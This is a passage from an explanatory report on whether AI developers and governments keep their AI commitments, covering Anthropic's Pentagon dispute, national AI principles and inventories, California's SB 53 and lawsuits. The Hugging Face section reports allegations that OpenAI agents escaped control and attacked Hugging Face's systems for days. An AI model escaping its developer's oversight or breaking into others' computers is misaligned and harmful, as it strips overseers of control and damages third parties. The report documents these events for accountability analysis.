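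The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, the first time an American company had received the label. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had handled the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

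### What the refusal cost

The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic had announced that month that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the contract made up less than 1 percent of it. Anthropic told the district court that the blacklisting could cost it far more if the measures stood, including half or more of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

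Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the designation has already cost it billions. In the court order, however, the billions are a forecast of losses if the measures remain in force, and an injunction suspended many of them in late March. The loss so far may be much smaller. Anthropic may also have gained customers and recruits who admired the refusal. Still, Hegseth made his threat before Amodei refused, so the company knowingly risked much more than the loss of one contract.

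### Two courts and two designations

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, denied the company due process and exceeded its authority under the law on supply chain risks. The Pentagon had not described Anthropic as a risk until their dispute became public. It had also abandoned its claim that the company could tamper with Claude once the military had installed it. Lin set aside the supply chain risk designation, but she stressed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Anthropic could thus lawfully lose a contract because of its position, but the wider punishment was unlawful.

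The ruling did not end the blacklisting, because Hegseth had designated the company under two different laws and Lin's case covered only one. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Michael saying that the label still applied. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised tasks.

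On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The government has also appealed Lin's March injunction in the California case, and that appeal was still open in October, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving to other suppliers and had finished about two-thirds of the transition by June, MeriTalk reports.

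The September ruling, if it stands, makes such promises riskier for every developer. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that American firms would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a serious case for the Pentagon's position. Thayer, who also filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that commanders can't plan around a crucial supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. His argument is a good reason to switch suppliers, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

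### A promise kept to the letter

Critics object that Anthropic's red lines don't restrict most of warfare. They point to reports linking Claude to a strike on a school in Iran. Amodei replied that such a use would not violate the red lines, because a human made the final decision. There is little evidence about Claude's part in that strike. Fox News reported that the American military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and had said that humans make the final decisions, but this doesn't establish whether any AI system helped select the school. Anthropic can't settle the question either, because it can't see the Pentagon's prompts.

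Amodei's reply is consistent with what Anthropic had promised. His February statement listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses, and called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the company had no role in operational decisions. He offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost so that troops would not lose them during major combat operations. When Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an earlier operation, the company answered that it had no objection to that use.

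The red line's weakness is that it requires a human decision without specifying how much time or information the human must have. Suppose a model proposes 300 targets in a day and an officer spends 90 seconds on each. The officer works for seven and a half hours and makes every final decision, which satisfies the red line. But 90 seconds may be too short to discover that a building listed as a barracks is now a school. Amodei's reason for the limit is that models make mistakes too often to be trusted with lethal force, and that reason also applies when an officer approves nearly everything a model suggests.

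Anthropic also can't enforce the promise. According to the district court, the limits are purely contractual, and the company can't directly see how the military uses Claude. Strictly speaking, the customer makes the promise not to conduct mass surveillance, and Anthropic can refuse to sign a contract without that clause. It could go further and train new models to decline such work, but the appeals court's majority said the Pentagon could reasonably fear something close to that.

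The limits may have had little effect on what the military was doing at the time. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, they had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude. Hegseth's complaint was about control, and he told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Anthropic's heavy losses over the promise therefore reflect how much the Pentagon disliked being refused, and are a poor measure of how many surveillance programmes or weapons the promise prevented.

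Even so, a narrow limit that goes beyond the law can rule out uses that a broader-sounding one allows. Hours after Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon and said it had similar red lines. According to OpenAI, the contract allowed all lawful purposes, and its clause on autonomous weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, so that clause restricts it less than Anthropic's would have. OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance within days. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater", but he later apologised for the tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views.

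### Price, precision and deletion

Precision seems to have helped Anthropic hold its position. Its executives, its staff and journalists could all tell exactly which clause would break the promise. Google's rule was loose enough to let its managers either join or leave a military bid. But precision was not enough at OpenAI, which deleted its ban on "military and warfare" in an afternoon, even though it was the clearest of these rules.

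On paper, Anthropic's promise was not much harder to delete than Google's or OpenAI's. The limits were terms in a contract with a customer who wanted them removed, so nobody outside the company could have blocked the change. But by late February newspapers were covering the negotiations, and Amodei had defended the limits in a long essay and an interview, which constrained the company by making a retreat embarrassing. Google and OpenAI changed their rules when no deadline was approaching and no one had publicly asked them to choose.

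Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 suggests that whether a company keeps a promise depends on the kind of promise as well as the company's character. The same executives refused to give up the two red lines but rewrote the promise to pause training. Anthropic lost one customer over the red lines and risked losing others, whereas a long pause would have stopped its main business while rivals carried on. In the talks with the Pentagon, it also gave up most of its usage restrictions and kept the two it considered essential.

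Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that it meant what it promised. It is weaker evidence that the promise changed what the company did, because Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was unsafe for both uses, and a company that believed this might have refused without having promised anything.

Three companies are also too few to separate the possible causes. They differed in their leaders, size, dependence on government work and the kind of pressure they faced. Google made its promise after its staff revolted, OpenAI faced no public ultimatum, and only Anthropic had to answer a threat by a set deadline. Reporters or judges brought these cases to light, so a developer that conceded the same clause in a private negotiation would not appear among them. A fairer test would take every developer that the Pentagon asked to accept "all lawful uses" and compare its earlier limits with the terms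 it signed, but most of those contracts are secret.

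## Whether governments follow their own AI principles

Governments that ask AI companies for promises have also made promises about their own use of AI. These promises should be easier to check than a company's, because governments publish most of their rules and answer to auditors, courts and legislatures. Researchers can usually tell whether a government has written a policy, but they have much more trouble finding out whether it changed what any official did.

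### What a state takes on

The OECD adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019 and last revised it in May 2024. It contains five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI and five recommendations for national policy. A few of these come close to specifying an action. For example, people harmed by a system should get the information they need to challenge its output, and humans should be able to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. But qualifications such as "as appropriate" let each government decide how much these provisions require.

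The OECD's AI principles are part of a recommendation, which is not legally binding. States that adopt it are expected to "do their best" to follow it, but they face no penalty if they do nothing. They don't have to file reports, and nobody reviews their individual records. Instead, an OECD committee reports to the organisation's governing council on how the recommendation is working in general. It must do so within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that, so the next report is due by May 2029 and the one after could come as late as 2039.

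White & Case's *AI Watch* counted 46 adhering governments in July 2021. Alriyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* counts ten non-members of the OECD that have joined, including Saudi Arabia. With the OECD's 38 members, that makes 48 states.

According to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, governments had reported over 1,000 policy initiatives in line with its AI principles by May 2023. The OECD based its stocktaking that year on these self-reports. They came from more than 70 jurisdictions, well above the number that had adopted the principles. Many governments were therefore writing such policies without having adopted the principles, which makes the total weak evidence that adoption changed anything.

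UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics has far more adopters than the OECD's principles. All 193 of UNESCO's members at the time approved it in November 2021, though the United States was not then a member. UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit a recommendation to their national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it. That is slightly more than the OECD asks, but UNESCO can't penalise a member that ignores the recommendation or sends in a flattering report.

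UNESCO also offers a readiness assessment, launched in December 2022, which it describes as a way for countries to identify where they stand. A government can use the assessment to learn what it lacks, but the resulting report doesn't cover whether the government has broken its commitments. Chile was the first country to publish its results. UNESCO hired a Chilean consulting firm, which worked with the government and finished in under a year. By Índice Latam's count, about 50 countries were using the method while Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba were still preparing their reports. UNESCO published Saudi Arabia's assessment in December 2024. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) covers India's, which UNESCO launched jointly with India's electronics ministry.

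### Policies and practice in 135 countries

The Global Index on Responsible AI offers the broadest evidence on what governments do in practice. Its indicators are based on the OECD and UNESCO texts, and a local expert hired in each of 135 countries collected evidence for November 2023 to September 2025. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, which summarises the second edition from July 2026, reports an average score of about 35 out of 100. Where a country had a law, policy or guideline on a topic, the experts found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases overall and 45 percent in the Global South.

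Governments seem more willing to make rules for others than for themselves. About 58 percent of the countries had a framework on AI transparency, but only 18 percent required disclosure of the government's own systems. African governments had implemented about 66 percent of their frameworks on labour and skills but only 20 percent of those on ethics and sustainability. A government that wants a modern economy would probably pay for training courses anyway, so the higher rate for labour and skills resembles the high compliance that Downs and colleagues expected from treaties that require little.

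The index counts budgets, consultations and new offices as implementation, so a country could score well on implementation without any official making a different decision. It may also miss work that governments don't publicise. OECD membership is a poor guide to a country's score. South Korea, a member, scores 47.7, which is lower than the 51.6 scored by the Kyrgyz Republic, a non-member. The centre also campaigns for enforceable rules, and one of its main conclusions from the first edition, the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024), was that "AI governance does not translate into responsible AI".

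### Lessons from human rights treaties

Human rights treaties have a similar problem, since governments promise to restrain themselves and rarely face punishment if they don't. Oona Hathaway (2002) compared the records of 166 countries over nearly four decades on matters such as torture and fair trials. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally did no better than similar countries that had not, and sometimes did worse. She argued that ratifying a treaty also lets a government express support for the treaty's values. Where monitoring is weak, the government gets credit for this support whatever it does next, and critics may ease off.

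Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005) called this the paradox of empty promises. They studied 153 countries from 1976 to 1999 and also found that ratification did not generally improve a government's conduct, though conduct did improve in countries with more links to international campaigning groups. They argued that treaties help such groups indirectly, by giving them a standard the government has publicly accepted.

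Beth Simmons (2009) examined how human rights treaties work inside a country. A treaty can put an issue on the legislature's agenda, support a lawsuit, or give people a reason to organise. She found the largest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm autocracies. People in stable democracies already had most of the rights, and people in autocracies had little chance of enforcing them.

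The more negative results may partly reflect better monitoring. Christopher Fariss (2014) argued that human rights monitors have become stricter over time, which makes recent records look worse than they are. After he adjusted for this, ratifying the Convention Against Torture was associated with better conduct, not worse. Similarly, a government that starts listing its AI systems may look worse than one that lists none.

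Adopting the OECD principles fits Hathaway's account best, because monitoring is even weaker than under most human rights treaties and adoption brings some prestige. Alriyadh Daily reported Saudi Arabia's adoption of the principles as an achievement, alongside the country's third place in an OECD ranking. The mechanism Simmons described could still work for AI, but campaigners would need to know which systems their government uses and have some way to object. Only 36 of the 135 countries in the Global Index had a working arrangement for civil society groups to take part in AI governance.

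### American agencies and the 2020 order

American campaigners have more to rely on. In December 2020 President Trump ordered federal agencies to follow nine principles, including that their AI should be lawful, accurate, safe, understandable and regularly monitored. The order exempted the military, intelligence agencies and independent regulators. Every other agency had to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, identify any that conflicted with the principles, and plan how to fix them.

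In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked how far agencies had complied with this order, with an earlier order on American leadership in AI, and with a 2020 statute. They divided the three texts into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence on each in October and November 2022. They found that the government had met 11 (or perhaps 12, which fits the 27 percent they give) and missed seven, and they couldn't determine the status of 26.

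They also searched for the inventories, which agencies should have posted by March 2022.

| Agencies, late 2022 | Number | No published inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All that the order seemed to cover | 220 | 168 (76%) |
| Those with more than 400 staff | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Those with a documented use of AI | 49 | 23 (47%) |

The last row is the fairest measure, because some of the other agencies may have had nothing to list, and the order didn't say whether they had to report that. The published inventories had large gaps. Customs and Border Protection runs a facial recognition service for travellers and has a public website about it, but the service is missing from its parent department's inventory. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three offices, although another of its offices had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Energy also had to publish a plan for regulating AI,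 and wrote "None" in every section.

Lawrence and colleagues mostly blame a shortage of expertise and leadership, along with vague instructions. Research on empty promises applies less to this kind of failure, since an agency may sincerely intend to compile an inventory but have nobody to do it. Lawrence and colleagues accept that there are other explanations, such as agencies taking the order less seriously because a departing president had issued it.

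After they released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, published an inventory or an explanation. This looks like what Simmons described, with outsiders pressing a government to meet an obligation it has accepted. But Congress required the inventories by law at about the same time, so the agencies may have been responding to that.

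In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 15 of the 20 agency AI inventories it reviewed had incomplete or inaccurate data, and that two included uses that turned out not to be AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined 266 agencies under newer rules that required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan. Nearly half of the plans did not explain how the agency would make its inventory complete.

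The 2020 order has survived two changes of president. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites it as a basis for the inventories. The number of agencies reporting AI uses also rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

### What the newer inventories reveal

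*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual systems through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories, which grew from 710 entries to 3,611. The inventories had no consistent identifiers, so the researchers matched entries by title and description and checked doubtful pairs by hand. Agencies left fewer required answers blank in 2025, but they were no longer asked whether a system could act without direct human involvement or whether documentation was available for review.

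How much an agency must disclose about an AI system depends on how the agency itself classifies the system. Under the 2025 rules, agencies have to answer questions about testing, staff training, monitoring and appeals only for "high-impact" systems already in use. Of 272 systems that agencies had classed as affecting people's rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer in the top category a year later. Agencies moved 28 of these to "not high-impact", which requires no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. The other 16 went into an intermediate category that requires a written reason. The Department of Justice had 32 systems in that category and gave the same one-sentence reason for all of them.

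Even systems that stayed in the top category often had entries with little detail. Agencies reported established operator training for fewer than one in five of these systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs left the training question blank every time, and the Department of Justice always answered that training was in progress.

The United States has accepted an OECD principle that people should be able to challenge an AI system's output. The Department of Homeland Security used a tool called Hurricane Score in managing individual cases, and conceded that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter requirements for someone. In its 2024 inventory entry, the department described a process for contesting the outcome. In the 2025 entry, it said that the law precluded an appeal and did not explain the change. It retired the tool in July 2026. Outsiders could not have spotted the contradiction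 without the inventories, but there is no evidence that the principle led to the retirement.

An April 2026 deadline is a better test of whether the rules constrain agencies. By then, agencies had to put minimum safeguards in place for every high-impact system or stop using it. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs filled in the missing answers for its 90 deployed high-impact systems. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. If the department stopped using those four, that is among the clearest signs that the rules changed what an agency did.

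Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Department of Energy did this with two Copilot office assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may well be right, since a tool that drafts emails rarely affects anyone's rights. Agencies can instead request a waiver, which they have to report publicly, but FedScoop found hardly any in use. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

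This resembles the earlier model of company pledges, in which a heavy penalty has no effect if the company can easily rewrite its promise. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), an advocacy group, summed up the first year of the new rules as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". That seems about right, though almost all the evidence on practice still comes from what agencies wrote.

### Canada's required procedure

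Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, is more specific about what officials must do before they launch a system. It covers software that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers in federal institutions. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American AI risk guidance to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

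Before a department uses software to help decide who gets a benefit, officials complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that at the top two levels, a human must be involved at specific points and make the final decision. Since 2023, departments have also had to publish the assessment and the findings of any required peer review before launching the system.

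An outsider who knows about a Canadian system can look for its assessment, and a missing one is a clear breach. American inventories mostly describe systems that agencies have already started to build or use. Canadian officials answer the questionnaire about their own projects, so they could understate the effects, but anyone can read their answers. The Global Index gives the two countries similar scores, 55.2 for Canada and 53.3 for the United States.

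Canada also published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it and found that departments use 86 percent of them internally, and that the entries contain little information about staff training, uncertainty or the judgment of the people using the tools. The register alone can't show whether departments obey the directive. But a researcher could pick out the systems that help decide people's cases and check whether each has a published assessment, which would be a much better test than counting entries.

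Even full compliance with the directive might change few decisions. Like Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, the directive requires a human to decide but can't ensure that the person checks the software's recommendation carefully.

### Military principles

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last is the most concrete, since it requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles were department policy, so a defence secretary can change them without asking Congress.

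The standing of the US defense department's 2020 AI principles is unclear in 2026. Since Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" clauses, the only limit the department will accept from suppliers is that its use be lawful. The principles go beyond the law in places, for example by promising deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. A supplier that agrees to every lawful use cannot use its contract to hold the department to such a promise unless the contract includes it separately.

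States have also endorsed joint principles at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The table combines figures from RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, with the Spanish government's list of endorsements of REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
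| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit signed the declaration there, though others joined later. India and Israel are missing from the list of signatories, while Ukraine and Pakistan are on it. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, the declaration contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and proper testing and training. States are to share information about their oversight "where consistent with national security", so each can decide what to withhold.

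Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements of any kind. A country's refusal to sign even this undemanding declaration is therefore weak evidence of how it means to use AI in war. The United States had supported both previous documents before declining this one, so an endorsement is also a poor guide to a later administration's position.

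Military principles fit Hathaway's account better than Simmons's. Governments get some credit for endorsing them, while secrecy hides most breaches and courts are reluctant to second-guess commanders. A campaigner who suspects that officers approve targets without checking them has no inventory to consult, because the American one exempts the military. The UN General Assembly has begun a parallel process, with a first informal meeting planned for Geneva in June 2026. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* describes it as more formal and inclusive than the summits. The process gives governments that stayed out of the Spanish declaration another chance to take part, but a text that all of them could accept would probably commit them to even less.

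## When pledges become law, and when law fails to bind

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. But each company still decides most of what its framework contains, and the state can punish only the breaches it discovers.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states that major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The act therefore requires every large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. A developer counts as large if it has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

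The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The act does not specify any threshold or safeguard. A company that rarely uses outside testers could apparently satisfy the requirement on outside testing by describing its practice honestly.

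Several other duties leave the company less choice. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether it follows its framework. Employees who work on such risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them.

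The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators had reduced the cap from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Anthropic's revenue in February 2026 was running at about $14 billion a year, so the maximum fine for one violation would have equaled less than 40 minutes of sales. A court might count a long breach as many violations, which would raise the total, and a public finding that a company broke its safety rules could hurt it more than the fine.

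In the earlier model of signing, SB 53 raises the expected loss from breaking a promise but does much less to deter companies from rewriting one. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, which seems to let it drop a rule, release a model that would have broken the rule, and explain the change weeks later. The duty to justify changes should discourage the silent revisions that Zhu found, but the act sets no standard for a good justification.

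### The first alleged breach

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February and the first that OpenAI had placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released this one without them.

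OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The company conceded that its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence, only rough substitutes for one. It said it had clarified the ambiguous point in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode found nothing ambiguous in the documents.

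The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty is publicly known. If the case reached court, a judge would have to interpret a framework that OpenAI wrote. Courts often interpret ambiguous contract terms against the party that drafted them, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. The act excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework, so OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might not excuse a violation.

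Before SB 53, an outsider who caught a company ignoring its framework could only complain. Under the law, the Midas Project could allege a violation, and OpenAI had to defend its reading in public. But Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, also observed that the act demands little, since a company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments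 in March 2026, bringing the act closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's act still lets the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, which could spell out duties that the legislature left vague. California gave no agency a comparable general power over frameworks.

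In the EU, companies can use the code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but none of the large Chinese developers. The Commission also notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Companies that refuse must still show by other means that they comply with the act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025).

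These incentives make a signature weak evidence of sincerity. Mistral signed the EU code even though it had not kept its Seoul pledge to publish a framework. It faced few consequences for ignoring that pledge, whereas its duties under EU law would apply whether or not it signed the code.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Meet the act's duties, by following the code or otherwise |
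| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Position in late 2026 | In force; no known penalty | Not yet in force | Fines possible since August 2026 under the act's timetable; none known |

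For a company with $14 billion in turnover, the European maximum of 3 percent would be $420 million, or 420 times California's cap for a single violation.

### How older laws reach a broken promise

A company can also be liable for a promise that no AI law mentions. American consumer law doesn't generally require companies to make safety claims, but it forbids claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced privacy policies this way for decades. In 2014, it settled charges that Snapchat had deceived users by promising that their messages would disappear, when recipients could easily save them.

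Breaking a settlement can cost a company far more than the original deception. Facebook's voluntary privacy promises led to a binding order after the company broke them and the Federal Trade Commission stepped in. Facebook settled with the commission in 2012 and agreed to the order, which governed its future conduct. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

This route works only for statements specific enough to be proved false. Suppose a developer says that it cares deeply about safety and that an outside laboratory tests every model for six weeks before release. If the laboratory tested one model for only two weeks, a prosecutor could prove the testing claim false. The claim about caring would probably count as puffery, the legal term for vague praise that no reasonable person relies on.

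Securities law has a similar limit. Investors can sue over a false statement if it was important to them, the company knew or recklessly ignored that it was false, and they lost money because of it. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The judges regarded such codes as inherently aspirational. By contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission could check the factual claims of two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that they used AI in their services. The firms paid a combined $400,000 in 2024 to settle charges that these claims were false.

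Securities law also protects investors rather than the public. If a developer skipped a promised test and made more money as a result, its investors might have no loss to sue over. They would have a better case if the untested model caused a disaster and the shares collapsed.

### The suits over Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has become the main test of these older laws. It apparently fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that do actual harm. Under the act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially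 higher risk of catastrophe.

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main legal basis | Depends on what OpenAI promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | June | Deceptive and unfair practices | Partly |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | 29 September | Computer crime | No |
| California's attorney general | 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Partly |

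No court appears to have decided any of these cases, so the claims below are allegations except where OpenAI has accepted them. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. He says the company had removed safeguards from the models for testing and, weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Bonta also says the company has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

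The part of the case about promises is narrower. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. A court could find the assurances too vague to be deceptive. The nuisance claim would survive that finding, because it concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created and could be brought against a company that had promised nothing.

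The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53, even though SB 53 specifically penalises failing to follow a framework. The remedies may explain this. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only a fine for such a breach, and Bonta also wants a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models.

OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). That could be true and still be a weak defence, because a company that says it has a danger under control takes on a risk that quieter rivals avoid. OpenAI also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen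 messages to outsiders. If he is right, even a state with legal power to demand documents can struggle to verify what happened inside a developer.

The nonprofit's suit accuses OpenAI of breaking into computers without permission and does not rely on any promise, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A California law in effect since January prevents defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not the group suing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, so the group may have trouble using it. The group wants a court order, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

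Florida's suit predates the attack and concerns ChatGPT. The state's Attorney General wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, along with the company. If the state wins, that would change the incentives more than a fine on the company would, because the person who decides whether to keep a promise would bear some of the liability for breaking it.

Bonta may have another promise to enforce. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI signed a binding agreement with him in 2025, when it wanted to restructure. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. OpenAI made them in exchange for something it needed from the state, and it can't withdraw them by editing a web page. It is unclear whether Bonta will argue that the company broke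 them.

### New York City's bias audits

Legal force doesn't guarantee that anyone changes their conduct. New York City's Local Law 144, enforceable since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people from each group. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio, but doesn't require the employer to fix the software or stop using it.

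In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices to applicants at 391 employers. They found audits at 18 (5 percent) and notices at 13 (3 percent).

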